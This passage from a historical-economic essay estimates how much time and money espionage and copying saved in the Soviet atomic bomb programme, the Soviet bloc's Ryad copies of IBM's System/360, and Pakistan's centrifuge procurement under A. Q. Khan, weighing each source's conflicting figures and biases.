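### Why the information saved so little money

Los Alamos and the separate research budget together took less than 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money, according to the American accounts, which suggests that stolen research could have saved the Soviet Union only a small part of the bomb's cost.

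The Soviets mostly didn't skip the methods that had worked badly for the Americans, though doing so could have saved them more. Soviet leaders knew that the United States had used several methods, and Artemov writes that they decided to do the same. They planned one plant for plutonium, one for gaseous diffusion and one for electromagnetic enrichment. The first stage of the electromagnetic plant opened in late 1950 and turned out much less efficient than diffusion. The government closed it and gave the buildings to a nuclear weapons factory.

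The Soviets also struggled to make uranium diffusion work, even though they knew it had worked in Tennessee. In September 1949 their new diffusion plant in the Urals was still failing to produce uranium that met the required quality. Beria came to question the managers, gave them three months to fix the problem and told them to "dry crusts", a Russian expression for getting ready for prison. Daily output did not exceed the planned level until late 1950. According to Artemov, Soviet specialists had developed this technology on their own, so espionage may have helped less here than with the bomb's design.

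### How much time did it save?

Estimates of the time saved are vague. According to Carnegie Corporation's summary, Holloway's book credits espionage with saving months or even years. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 1994 that the spies may have saved about two years "according to some estimates". *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples* doesn't give a number in its abstract, but it gives equal weight to the Soviet Union's own efforts and to foreign experience, learned mainly through intelligence. Chernyshev considers intelligence paramount before 1945 and Soviet work more important afterwards. He works for the laboratory that designed the bomb, which might give him a reason to play down the spies' role, but he also wants Russia to make Fuchs a national hero.

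To assess these claims, one has to know what was holding the project up. Teams can work on a bomb's design and its nuclear material at the same time. If the design takes D years and the material takes M years, then

time to the first bomb = whichever is longer, D or M

A stolen design brings the bomb forward only if designing it would have taken longer than producing the fissile material. The Soviet Union took four years to produce its material, counting from August 1945, when Stalin put Beria in charge. The stolen design therefore saved two years if Soviet physicists would have needed six to design a bomb unaided, and no time if they could have done it in three.

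The plant finished the plutonium parts in August 1949, and the test took place on the 29th of that month, so the designers were probably waiting for the plutonium. By 1951 the same laboratory was testing a bomb that used enriched uranium and more of the laboratory's own ideas. This suggests that an unaided design would not have been many years behind, although by then the designers had learned a lot from building the 1949 copy of the American bomb.

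A shortage of uranium held back plutonium production. Soviet mines produced 2 tonnes of uranium in 1944 and 7 tonnes in 1945. The first experimental reactor used about 48 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide, and the first production reactor needed 150 tonnes of uranium. Chernyshev concludes that an earlier decision to build the bomb would not have produced it much sooner, because the country lacked uranium.

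The Soviet Union relieved this shortage partly by seizing about 100 tonnes of uranium from Germany in 1945. According to Chernyshev, Kurchatov told Khariton that this uranium let the reactor start several years earlier. The remark is second-hand and may be exaggerated, but if it is even half right, the captured uranium was worth at least as much as Fuchs's reports. The Soviets also recruited about 250 German specialists, including Nikolaus Riehl, who contributed greatly to producing pure uranium metal.

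However, the spies did save some time, because their reports also affected how quickly the Soviets could produce the material. Without the news from London, Stalin might not have restarted uranium research in September 1942, when the Germans were at Stalingrad. Kurchatov might have taken longer to settle on plutonium. In December 1945 the government ordered the plutonium plant a year before his first experimental reactor worked, which was much less risky because American reactors had already succeeded.

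But by then much of this knowledge was public. Hiroshima had shown that a bomb was possible, and the US government had published Smyth's official account of the project. A Soviet edition of 30,000 copies followed in 1946, priced at 5 rubles each. Espionage can be credited only with what the Soviets learned from it before August 1945, or with what Smyth left out.

Britain took longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, although its information was at least as good. Its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and came home knowing much of what Fuchs told Moscow, and Fuchs himself joined the British programme. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952, almost six years after deciding to build one in January 1947. The Soviet Union took four years from August 1945. The most likely explanation is that Stalin gave his project a far higher priority.

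Two years therefore looks like a reasonable upper estimate for the time espionage saved. Most of the saving probably came from being confident early about which route to take, and less from the design itself.

### Trying to keep the bomb American

The United States had tried to keep the bomb to itself. It hid the wartime project from most of Congress, but Soviet intelligence still learned of it. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 restricted the sharing of nuclear information with foreign governments and set penalties up to death for disclosing it. Fuchs had left Los Alamos that June, so the act came too late to protect what he knew. It mainly cut off the British, who had helped develop the bomb.

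General Groves also tried to control the supply of uranium. He used the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American agency meant to secure ore for the Manhattan Project and to control the world market (Nuclear Museum, *Combined Development Trust*, 2014). Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program* reports that Groves deposited $37.5 million for the Trust between 1944 and 1947, in an account exempt from the usual auditing. That was about 2 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost.

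The largest purchase came from the Belgian Congo. The U.S. State Department's *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs*, a 1944 diplomatic note, records an agreement to buy ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, from December 1945, Groves described the Trust's policy as seeking exclusive control of all deposits. He hoped to exhaust the Congo mines within ten years and gain complete control of Portugal's uranium. The Trust also agreed to pay 15 per cent extra on the American share of two new Congo contracts, because the seller wanted the price tied to gold, which US law did not allow. The premium therefore compensated for currency risk and did not result from a bidding war with Moscow.

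On paper, the policy was very successful. Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, estimated that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of the uranium output of existing producers. He thought the Soviet Union's ores were far inferior and would probably be unavailable unless it "completely disregarded" the costs of production.

Stalin came close to doing that. Groves had in effect judged the Soviet Union by a commercial test that it wasn't following. He also misjudged where the ore would come from. His letter named China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa as places where new deposits might turn up, but the Soviet Union got most of its uranium from Eastern Europe, which its army had occupied. Chernyshev says that about 73 per cent of the uranium it had accumulated by 1949 came from abroad, while Artemov puts the East European share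 at 80 per cent. The Soviet uranium supply for 1949 reached 86 per cent of the American supply.

The Trust may still have caused some delay, but it is hard to say how much. Soviet uranium was scarce before the Trust existed. Physics Today's *Soviet uranium boosters* notes that in June 1941 the Soviet Union had no significant infrastructure for extracting the ore and had located no promising deposits. The Trust's purchases kept Congo ore off the market, but Belgium might well have refused to sell it to Stalin anyway.

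American forecasters expected the Soviet bomb much later than it came. Historians commonly report that Groves expected it to take up to 20 years. In 1948 he still wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the "precision industry, technical skill or scientific numerical strength" to come close to matching the Manhattan Project. The CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable one, and repeated both on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts gave the 1953 date again in September, after the test and three days before President Truman announced it.

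Groves was right that industry mattered more than secrets, but he underestimated how fast a government could build that industry if it took workers, factories and materials from other uses. Stolen information spared the Soviet Union some research and much of the doubt about which route to choose. It could not replace ore, pure materials or engineers who knew how to run a plant. When a Soviet factory first tried to make graphite for the reactors, its staff decided that the required purity was impossible, although American reactors already ran on graphite. Beria's committee could insist that they try again, but the staff still had to work out how to make graphite that pure.

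## What did the Soviet bloc gain and lose by copying IBM's mainframes?

Copying IBM gave the Soviet bloc its first large family of computers that could run the same programs. The machines arrived about three years late and worked less well than IBM's, and there is no good evidence that copying them cost less than IBM had spent on the originals. The task also differed from copying the atomic bomb, where one working copy was a great success, because the bloc needed thousands of reliable computers and IBM kept bringing out better ones.

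### Why IBM's System/360 was worth copying

IBM announced System/360, a line of mainframe computers, in 1964. All the models shared one architecture, meaning the set of instructions that programs can use and the form in which the machine stores data, though their circuits could differ. A customer could therefore write a program for a small model and later run it on a bigger one, and a large stock of software was soon available for the line.

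The Soviet Union made about 800 computers in 1970, while the United States made about 16,000, according to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971). Most Soviet models couldn't run each other's programs. Users also modified their machines so much that two computers of the same model were often incompatible, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977). The Minsk-32, perhaps the most common Soviet machine for data processing, ran for an average of 20 hours before something failed. American machines could run for several hundred hours, according to an estimate in the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973).

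### Choosing what to copy

The insiders' account comes mainly from memoirs by two participants, on the website of the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, wrote *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* and a sequel. Victor Przhijalkovskiy, who became the programme's chief designer in 1977, wrote the *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. Both men had wanted to follow IBM, so neither is neutral about whether it was a good idea.

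In 1966 the state economic plan called for a family of compatible computers named Ryad (Russian for "row" or "series"), later officially called the Unified System. The ministry responsible first turned to the Moscow institute of Sergei Lebedev, who had just designed the BESM-6, a fast computer built entirely from Soviet technology. Lebedev's scientists were sceptical about IBM's System/360 and about compatibility in general, and they did little on the project. Lebedev thought that large and small computers would solve different kinds of problem, so nobody would need to move programs between them. Other leading designers were busy getting their own machines into production and thought they could still improve them a great deal.

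In January 1967 a commission under the academician A. A. Dorodnitsyn recommended IBM's architecture, so that the new computers could use IBM's software. According to Przhijalkovskiy, nobody proposed an alternative. The ministry then gave Levin's design bureau six months to finish the pilot project. Some officials may have decided earlier. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalls that a senior member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision about ten years before the article, which would be around the time IBM announced the machines.

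By 1969 the main dispute was about which foreign design to follow. Bashir Rameev, who had created the Soviet Ural computers, wanted to switch to machines that ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany made under an American licence. These were similar to System/360, and the European firms were willing to help. His opponents replied that IBM's software was better and that much of the preparatory work was already done. In December the minister and the leaders of the Academy confirmed the choice of IBM. Rameev and the deputy minister who had supported him left the project.

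Levin adds that the government had considered buying licences from ICL and Siemens, but the foreign currency did not arrive in time. The Soviet government could assign thousands of its own engineers to a project by decree, but it had to earn the dollars and pounds for a licence through exports. It may therefore have chosen a method that used far more labour than a Western firm would have thought sensible.

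### From manuals to working machines

The project began by collecting documents. IBM had to supply manuals to customers all over the world, and Soviet bookshops sold translations of some of them. Two of Levin's colleagues studied the available papers and worked out which others the project still needed. By 1978 the Soviet Union had acquired almost everything that IBM offered to System/360 users, according to a RAND report quoted in *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, a history of Soviet computing.

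The engineers also needed real IBM machines to study. The CIA reported in 1977 that the Soviet Union had secretly acquired an unknown number of System/360s in the mid-to-late 1960s, and that East Germany had secretly acquired an IBM computer or its main components. Western governments had also approved some for export to Eastern Europe. The memoirs suggest that such machines were much scarcer. In *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, Levin writes that Soviet programmers could travel to East Germany in 1970 to use an IBM computer, and that his own institute got a second-hand one, under licence, in 1971. Both accounts could be true if the secretly acquired machines went to other institutes.

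The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR and Eastern Europe* (1980) concludes that technical documents, both public and proprietary, helped the Ryad's designers more than IBM's hardware did.

The copiers next had to adapt the software, which was hardest for the programs closest to the circuits. The lowest level in most System/360 models was the microcode, a set of stored steps that told the circuits how to carry out each instruction. IBM had written it for its own components. Soviet components ran at different speeds, so IBM's microcode was practically useless to the copiers. Some evidence suggests that they tried to use it anyway in the ES-1020, one of the smallest models, and that this caused failures in the first machines. They eventually had to write their own microcode to imitate IBM's instructions.

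The operating system, one level up, manages the computer's memory and devices and runs the users' programs. The copiers could reuse much more here. They kept IBM's English commands, so some operators had to work with a dictionary. But Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. The hardware differences caused many small problems, and young programmers found it demoralising to translate somebody else's work. They also lacked experience in testing large systems, and testing was hard to learn from manuals.

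Application programs, such as those for accounts or stock control, were easy to get, but many needed more memory than the copied machines had or were designed for users in American businesses. A team in Hungary tried to run an IBM program on an ES-1020 and failed.

### Rebuilding the hardware from weaker parts

Soviet engineers mostly copied the System/360's architecture and designed the circuits themselves. They built these circuits from chips, which combine several transistors on one piece of silicon, and the chips were also copies. The circuit diagrams of early Soviet chips were identical to those of a series that the American firm Texas Instruments had introduced in the early 1960s. When the factories had trouble making these chips, the designers added an extra transistor to get comparable speed.

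The results were still poor. Przhijalkovskiy writes that the Soviet chips performed only half as well as the American ones and that the series lacked the more complex types. The chemical industry couldn't reliably supply the plastic needed to seal the chips, and many failed in use as a result. Military customers got first choice of the better chips. Workers at the computer plants wired panels and inserted components by hand, and they tested the assemblies with voltmeters, whereas most Western firms tested theirs with computers.

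Relying on Western literature could also mislead the designers. The ES-1050, a large model, used circuit boards with 12 layers, while American designers typically used no more than four for comparable circuits. The CIA suspected that Soviet engineers had read the many Western articles praising multilayer boards and hadn't noticed that American firms were losing enthusiasm for them because so many came out faulty. Some ES-1050s reportedly worked barely or not at all for long periods after installation.

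The smaller models were better but missed their targets. The ES-1020 ran at 15,000 to 17,000 operations a second instead of the planned 20,000, and the ES-1030 at 60,000 to 70,000 instead of 100,000. Both typically came with a quarter of the planned memory.

### Sharing the work among allies

In late 1968 the Soviet Union persuaded Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland to join the project to copy IBM's mainframes, although most had their own computer plans and several had licences for Western designs. The partners divided up the models, with Hungary taking the smallest, Bulgaria working on the ES-1020, Poland on the ES-1030 and East Germany on the ES-1040. The Soviet Union kept the two largest and also developed versions of the smaller ones.

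Copying IBM's mainframes worked very unevenly across the bloc. Hungary built its model from a French design that couldn't run IBM programs. By the end of 1975 Poland had produced only one prototype of the ES-1030, while its own computers, based on a British licence, were selling well. Bulgaria began building 14 plants in the hope of large exports to the Soviet Union, mainly of disk drives and other equipment.

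East Germany was the exception. Its engineers took an IBM machine apart, measured and analysed the pieces, and tried to copy the physical layout as well as the architecture. Their ES-1040 was reliable and could run an unmodified IBM operating system. The East Germans had access to West German know-how and were willing to use Western components, which probably explains much of their success. Even so, they needed at least 7,000 man-years of scientific and engineering work to reach production prototypes. That would be $210 million for one model at an invented cost of $30,000 a man-year.

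### Was it cheaper than inventing it?

The only total for the whole programme is Dorodnitsyn's 1967 estimate of 10 billion rubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate. The CIA put the cost of developing System/360 at $5 billion, so the estimate for copying it was 2.8 times as high.

This ratio is too unreliable to use. Dorodnitsyn's figure was a forecast, made before most of the work had started, and an official exchange rate is a poor guide to real costs in a planned economy. The forecast also looks too high for the early years. From 1971 to 1975 the Soviet computer industry's entire output was worth about 9 billion rubles, and Ryad computers accounted for only 0.9 billion of that. Spending 10 billion rubles on developing Ryad would have meant investing more than ten times the value of the machines produced in those years, unless the figure also covered new factories and many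 years of later work. The CIA doesn't explain where the $5 billion figure for the American side comes from, and historians usually take it to include factories as well as design.

Other comparisons have problems too:

| Comparison | Soviet bloc | United States | Ratio | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development cost | $13.8 billion | $5 billion | 2.8 | A forecast, converted at the official rate |
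| People | 300,000 in the programme | 172,000 in the whole computer industry, 1972 | 1.7 | The Soviet figure may include people who also did other work |
| Price of a medium-sized machine | $1.24 million (ES-1030) | $250,000 (IBM 360/40) | 5.0 | The Soviet price reflects costly early production |
| Price of a large machine | $4.83 million (ES-1050) | $1.7 million (IBM 360/65) | 2.8 | The state may have subsidised the Soviet price |
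| Time to produce the operating systems | About as long as IBM | | About 1 | A judgement by Western experts |

The figure of 300,000 people comes from Soviet sources. M. E. Rakovskiy, the planning official who chaired the intergovernmental commission in charge, put the workforce at 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers at 70 plants. The CIA found this astonishingly high. It estimated that 25,000 American workers could have made 3,000 small Ryad systems a year, including the chips and the attached equipment.

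These comparisons can't support a precise ratio of the copier's cost to the original cost, but they all suggest it was one or more. It would therefore be hard to argue from this case that copying costs only a small fraction of the original. As with the Soviet bomb, designing the machines was a smaller part of the job than learning to manufacture them.

Some of the extra cost came from military requirements rather than from copying. The partners gave Soviet military inspectors final control over development, and the Ministry of Defence, which went on to buy no more than a fifth of the computers, required all the hardware to survive shocks of at least 15 times the force of gravity. Przhijalkovskiy writes that this made the computers heavier, slower to develop and notably more expensive.

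The known purchases of foreign equipment and technology cost much less than the programme itself. The Soviet Union bought several dozen etching machines for circuit boards, worth about $2 million, mostly from American firms. Later it built a large circuit-board plant in Minsk with a French company for $55 million. In 1973 the CIA expected it to import $100 million to $200 million of production equipment and technology over the next few years. Even the top of that range is less than 2 per cent of Dorodnitsyn's estimate of $13.8 billion, though the share would be larger if he overestimated. These figures exclude whatever the intelligence services spent. CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls, had kept the Soviet Union from buying complete chip factories, but a good deal of individual equipment got through.

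### The collection system behind it

Computers were one target of a much larger Soviet effort to collect Western technology. *A Tale of the Mirror World* quotes the CIA's director, William Casey, who told Congress in 1982 that the KGB had recruited about 100 young scientists and engineers a year for this effort over the previous 15 years. Another 400 to 500 people in Moscow decided what to look for and assessed what came back. If most of the recruits stayed, the effort employed close to 2,000 people, about twice the staff of an operation in RAND's top class, OC5. But they covered every field of technology, and Casey may have overstated the threat because he was describing an adversary to legislators at a tense point in the Cold War.

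Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, handed over the Farewell papers in 1981 and 1982. A 1985 CIA report described how the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet arms production, gathered the ministries' requests for foreign technology and assigned them to the collecting agencies. The ministries also reported how much money the results had saved them.

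Those claimed savings deserve a lot of caution. A ministry that wanted more foreign technology had a strong reason to exaggerate how useful the last batch had been. The CIA published the claims while the US government was pressing its allies for tighter export controls, and large savings helped its case. It is also unclear how a ministry would have calculated a saving, since it had to guess the cost of research it never did. Such guesses can be badly wrong. Ryad's planners expected copying to save both time and money, but the software took about as long to develop as the original.

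### How many machines, and how late?

The planners wanted to start series production in 1970. In August 1973 the CIA judged the programme at least three years late. According to the agency's later paper, series production began in late 1972, and only for the two smallest models that the Soviet Union was making.

Output then rose quickly, from 10 machines in 1971 to 886 in 1975, mostly because Soviet factories switched from older models. The bloc built about 1,700 machines in those five years, or 11 to 14 per cent of the 12,000 to 15,000 that Rakovskiy had led people to expect.

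Accounts of the programme often cite an even larger goal of 35,000 machines by 1980. That number comes from what Soviet computer officials told an American consulting firm, and the government never published a production target. *A Tale of the Mirror World* applies the number to the whole Warsaw Pact, but the CIA's version refers to the Soviet Union alone. The number does fit other statements from the time. If the bloc had built 12,000 to 15,000 machines by 1975 and then 3,000 to 5,000 a year, which the CIA inferred was the aim, it would have had 27,000 to 40,000 by 1980. So 35,000 was probably a real hope of some officials, but it is weak evidence of a formal plan.

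In 1977 the CIA forecast that the Soviet Union might have 5,000 Ryads in use by 1980. A commonly quoted total for the whole bloc is more than 15,000 by the time production ended in the 1990s. Even if that is right, the programme took about 25 years to build fewer than half the machines that officials had hoped for in its first decade.

Copying IBM's mainframes changed a lot for Soviet users. By 1979 the copies, called Ryad machines, made up about 72 per cent of Soviet computers, according to Przhijalkovskiy, and their owners had standard operating systems, six programming languages and a national maintenance service. But they used the machines inefficiently. The CIA found that operating a computer took two and a half to three times as many people in the Soviet Union as in the West.

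### Did copying lock in the lag?

Critics of the decision argue that a country that copies can never catch up, as Kapitsa had said about the bomb. The timing partly supports this. The first Ryads went into series production seven or eight years after System/360. By then IBM had replaced it with System/370, and the bloc began work on a second generation, Ryad II, to match it. Those machines were just coming into production in the late 1970s, again roughly eight years behind.

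The BESM-6 is the critics' best example of what the Soviet Union gave up. When it appeared in the late 1960s, it was about half as fast as the world's fastest computers. The designers of the ES-1050 aimed for roughly the same speed as the BESM-6, but their machine was still not in series production in 1975.

However, the Soviet Union lagged before it began copying. In 1969 Dorodnitsyn told a state committee that the country's software had reached about the American level of 1960. That nine-year gap is slightly more than the seven-year lag the CIA estimated for general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. (Its 1977 paper put the lag at about ten years.) Also, the BESM-6 was a machine for scientists, with software that was incompatible with most other computers. Soviet factories built only a few hundred in more than 15 years, so it couldn't have met the demand that Ryad was meant to serve.

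A new Soviet architecture would probably not have avoided the problems that held Ryad back, because it would have had to use the same unreliable chips. It would also have needed its own software. A Polish computer, the ES-1032, offers something close to a natural experiment. It had the same architecture as the Soviet models, but its designers used the original Texas Instruments chips, better circuit boards and semiconductor memory. They fitted the processor, memory and input-output channels into one cabinet, while comparable Soviet models needed three. Przhijalkovskiy concluded that components mattered far more than architecture, and complained that Soviet officials went on arguing about architecture anyway.

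I find that reply mostly convincing, but copying also had drawbacks. By 1980 the bloc's programmers had translated IBM's operating systems without significantly improving them, and the CIA thought the programmers didn't fully understand why IBM had designed them that way. The bloc also had to keep following IBM to stay compatible, and IBM was moving more of its operating system into proprietary microcode, which was much harder to get than a manual. The CIA expected the bloc to respond by targeting IBM itself. It also expected that in the late 1980s the bloc would still be using computers comparable to Western models from the early 1970s.

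## How much did Pakistan pay for its uranium centrifuges?

Pakistan probably paid between $150 million and $450 million over about ten years for a uranium enrichment plant and related work. The range is wide because Pakistan has never published accounts. The low figures come from Pakistanis who wanted the programme to look cheap, and the $450 million figure comes from a plan that predates most of the spending.

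An enrichment centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in the uranium-235 that a bomb needs. As with gaseous diffusion, a plant must repeat this step many times, so it needs many machines.

### From the 1971 war to the 1998 tests

In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then a government minister, told a British journalist that if India got the bomb, Pakistanis would "eat grass" if necessary to get one too. In December 1971 Pakistan lost a war with India, and its eastern half became Bangladesh. A month later Bhutto, who now led the country, gathered his nuclear scientists in Multan and asked them for a bomb within three years. According to *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?* (Perkovich 2006), Bhutto promised to spare no expense.

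The scientists first planned to use plutonium and began negotiating with a French company for a plant to extract it. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier governments tightened their rules and the plutonium route began to look slow. That year Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist in the Netherlands, wrote to Bhutto and offered to help enrich uranium. Khan worked for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that was developing centrifuges to make fuel for power stations. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with designs he had copied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005). *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology* (Boer, van der Keur and colleagues, 2004) attributes this to poor security and to help from his former teachers and colleagues, some of it unwitting.

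Accounts still differ on who deserves credit for what followed. Chaudhri (2006), in *Pakistani Nuclear Program 2-5*, sides with the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, Khan's great rival, and writes that it had started an enrichment project in 1974 and had already chosen a site at Kahuta, near Islamabad. But Khan said in a television interview, Aaj News' *Pakistan: Dr Abdul Qadeer Khan Discusses Nuclear Program* (2009), that he inspected the site in 1975 and found no progress. In 1976 he took charge of a laboratory at Kahuta that was mostly autonomous from the Commission, according to the Nuclear Museum.

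The date of Pakistan's success is also uncertain. Khan said that his team first enriched uranium in April 1978, reached weapons grade by early 1983 and had a bomb ready in December 1984. US intelligence dated Pakistan's first highly enriched uranium to 1986, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program*. So Pakistan took seven to ten years after Khan's return to make material for a bomb. It tested its first bombs in May 1998, two weeks after India tested three of its own.

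### Buying parts instead of plants

The plutonium plant Pakistan was buying from France was easy to stop because a single government could cancel it. The United States pressed France to withdraw and offered to sell Pakistan 110 attack aircraft if it gave up the plant. France revoked the contract in August 1978. Perkovich thinks the plant had become something of a decoy by then, since the centrifuge project was moving ahead in secret with no single supplier.

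Pakistan had begun buying centrifuge parts one at a time. In July 1975 the Commission sent an official, S. A. Butt, to the embassy in Brussels to buy tools, parts and materials across Europe. Chaudhri lists many of his purchases. A Dutch company delivered 6,500 steel tubes between 1976 and 1979, and a Swiss company made specialised valves. Another Swiss company built the unit that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges and collects it afterwards. The unit was so large that Pakistan chartered three military transport planes to carry it home. Butt also arranged to buy up to 10,000 small centrifuge parts from a French firm. French customs forbade the sale, but the firm sent part of the order through Belgium, along with the tools for making the rest.

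Most of these goods also had ordinary industrial uses and were not on any control list, so selling them was often legal. Governments sometimes noticed but saw no reason to act. In 1975 Pakistan approached the British firm Emerson about inverters, devices that control the speed of electric motors. *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), a summary of British Foreign Office papers, records that British, Dutch and German officials knew of the approach that autumn and proposed no further action. The model was unclassified, inverters had many other uses, and nobody yet regarded Pakistan as a sensitive country.

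Khan's personal contacts helped too. Transnational Institute's *Project Butter Factory* stresses his friendship with Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman he had known since college. Slebos said on television that he used a network of "hundreds of European enterprises", according to SpaceWar. Germany was an especially easy place to buy, which PRIF, a German peace research institute, blames on lax laws and even laxer enforcement from the 1970s to the 1990s.

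Some purchases went through other companies, which may have hidden the real customer. The best-documented example is the inverters, which Butt ordered in 1977 through a firm called Weargate. The first shipment reached Pakistan in August 1978. Chaudhri describes Weargate as a subsidiary of Emerson, but *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023) mentions a contract between Weargate and Emerson, so Weargate was more likely a middleman.

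Frank Allaun, a British member of parliament, eventually warned the Department of Trade about how the inverters might be used. Officials found that export controls did not cover them and, according to *Pages 171-180 from FCO 372113* (2023), agreed to amend the rules.

*Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023) notes that Pakistan already had similar inverters, engineers trained to repair them and enough information to have an ordinary electronics company make more. This argument suited a company that wanted to keep its order, but later events partly support it. Chaudhri writes that two Commission officials obtained several more shipments of inverters and transformers in 1980.

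Khan said that as Pakistan lost access to European suppliers, his laboratory bought the same equipment through Kuwait, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. The laboratory also began to make more of its own equipment. In *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment*, he claims that Pakistan switched to making even sophisticated electronic and vacuum equipment itself. Koch and Topping (1997), in *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program*, credit the laboratory with only "some ability" to produce centrifuge parts. Pakistan was still buying abroad in the mid-1990s, when China reportedly sold it 5,000 magnets suitable for centrifuges.

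Khan's team also saved time by buying equipment, making prototypes, setting up a pilot plant and planning the main plant all at once, much as the Manhattan Project had done. This was probably wasteful. Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that Pakistan had made 14,000 centrifuges by the time Kahuta started up but was running only 1,000.

### The few prices on record

The price of Emerson's inverters is one of the few that are public. *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023) describes a £1.25 million contract for 12 large inverters, or about £104,000 each. At the exchange rate of the time, the contract was worth roughly $2.4 million, less than 2 per cent of the lowest estimate of Kahuta's cost.

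That price allows a rough check on the totals. Chaudhri mentions another order for about 60 inverters. If each cost as much as one of the 12 large ones, the bill would have been about $12 million, half of what Khan said he spent in a year. They may have been smaller and cheaper, but the example suggests that an annual budget of $20 million to $25 million was tight in the years of heavy buying.

Writers on the Khan network often say that Pakistan paid well above the market price. This is plausible, because a seller who suspects what his goods are for will want more money to cover the risk. The Los Angeles Times reports that some former Urenco subcontractors got rich from the trade, but large orders at normal prices could also have made them rich.

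Khan boasted that suppliers "begged us to purchase their goods", and sellers who compete for an order usually can't charge much extra. Emerson told British officials in 1980 that it had lost money on its contract with Weargate, perhaps because the new export controls blocked some deliveries. I know of no published prices for the same item sold to both Pakistan and an ordinary customer, which would be needed to measure any premium Pakistan paid.

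The sellers' attitude probably mattered more than the premium. According to Chaudhri, the British firms assumed Pakistan couldn't operate such sophisticated equipment and the inverters would rust in their packing cases. But a few days after the first shipment arrived, Emerson received a telexed request for a long list of complicated modifications.

### Five totals that don't agree

The lowest total comes from Shahryar Khan, then Pakistan's foreign secretary, who said Kahuta cost less than $150 million (Albright and Hibbs 1992, *Pakistan's bomb*, cited by Nuclear Weapon Archive). Most of the other totals appear in *The Price of Nonconventional Security* (Asim Bashir Khan 2016), in which an economist tries to work out what Pakistan's nuclear weapons cost.

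| Figure | Who gave it | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $150 million | Shahryar Khan, foreign secretary | The Kahuta plant |
| $20 million to $25 million a year | A. Q. Khan | His own laboratory |
| $450 million | The Commission's request to Bhutto, February 1975 | A centrifuge plant, a uranium mine and the start of weapon design |
| $3.2 billion | An unnamed Pakistani official | Nuclear weapons and missiles since the early 1970s |
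| $12 billion | Hari Sud, a columnist | The whole programme, 1978–89 |

The first two figures fit together fairly well. If A. Q. Khan's laboratory spent $20 million to $25 million a year from 1976 until it reached weapons grade in early 1983, it spent about $140 million to $175 million in total. But their agreement is weak confirmation, since both men had reasons to give a low figure. The United States had cut off aid to Pakistan in 1990 because of the bomb, and a foreign secretary who hoped to have the aid restored would not want the programme to look expensive. A. Q. Khan was defending his reputation, and he told Aaj News that he had written an article to show that the programme was not expensive.

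He also said the total over 25 years was less than half of 58 billion rupees, or under 29 billion. The dollar equivalent depends heavily on the exchange rate used, because the rupee lost most of its value over the period. 29 billion rupees was worth about $2.9 billion at the rate of the late 1970s, but less than $500 million at the rate of 2001. His total is therefore compatible with his annual figure, but also with spending several times as high.

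Outsiders could not easily have checked what the programme spent. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who later wrote *Eating Grass*, a history of the programme, told the Los Angeles Times that A. Q. Khan "asked for and received autonomy and an unlimited budget", with no accountability. Aides to Pervez Musharraf, who seized power in 1999, said he imposed the laboratory's first audit requirements. A. Q. Khan could have had an unlimited budget and still spent modestly if most of what he asked for was cheap. The unlimited budget is more important than the final bill for judging what a state will pay.

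The $450 million is the most useful figure for the wider project because its scope is clear. However, it was a funding request, not a record of spending, and Bhutto approved it in February 1975, before A. Q. Khan returned to Pakistan permanently. Actual spending could easily have been higher, as it was with Roosevelt's $500 million. Chaudhri, who reports the figure, wants to show that the Commission planned the whole programme from the start, so he has some reason to emphasise a large, early commitment.

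Asim Bashir Khan converts the $450 million to $17.2 billion in 2015 dollars, but the answer should be about $2 billion, because American consumer prices rose less than fivefold between 1975 and 2015. He may have applied Pakistani inflation to a sum that was already in dollars. His other conversions have the same problem, so quoting them makes the programme look many times more expensive than it was.

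The official who gave the $3.2 billion figure said it was 7.8 per cent of the defence budget over 32 years. That is $100 million a year. The total includes missiles, which by A. Q. Khan's account Pakistan did not begin developing until 1988, and decades of making weapons after the first one. It is therefore a poor guide to the cost of getting the capability, but reasonable evidence that the whole programme cost far more than Kahuta.

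Sud's estimate of $12 billion is much too high. It includes $2 billion for the labour of 12,000 scientists and engineers between 1981 and 1989, or about $18,500 per person per year, when Pakistan's annual output per head was only a few hundred dollars. Asim Bashir Khan's estimate for 2014–15, when wages were much higher, allows about $3,200 for each of the 120,000 people in the programme. Sud's total also averages $1 billion a year, roughly half of what Pakistan spent on defence, and that much spending would have been very hard to hide.

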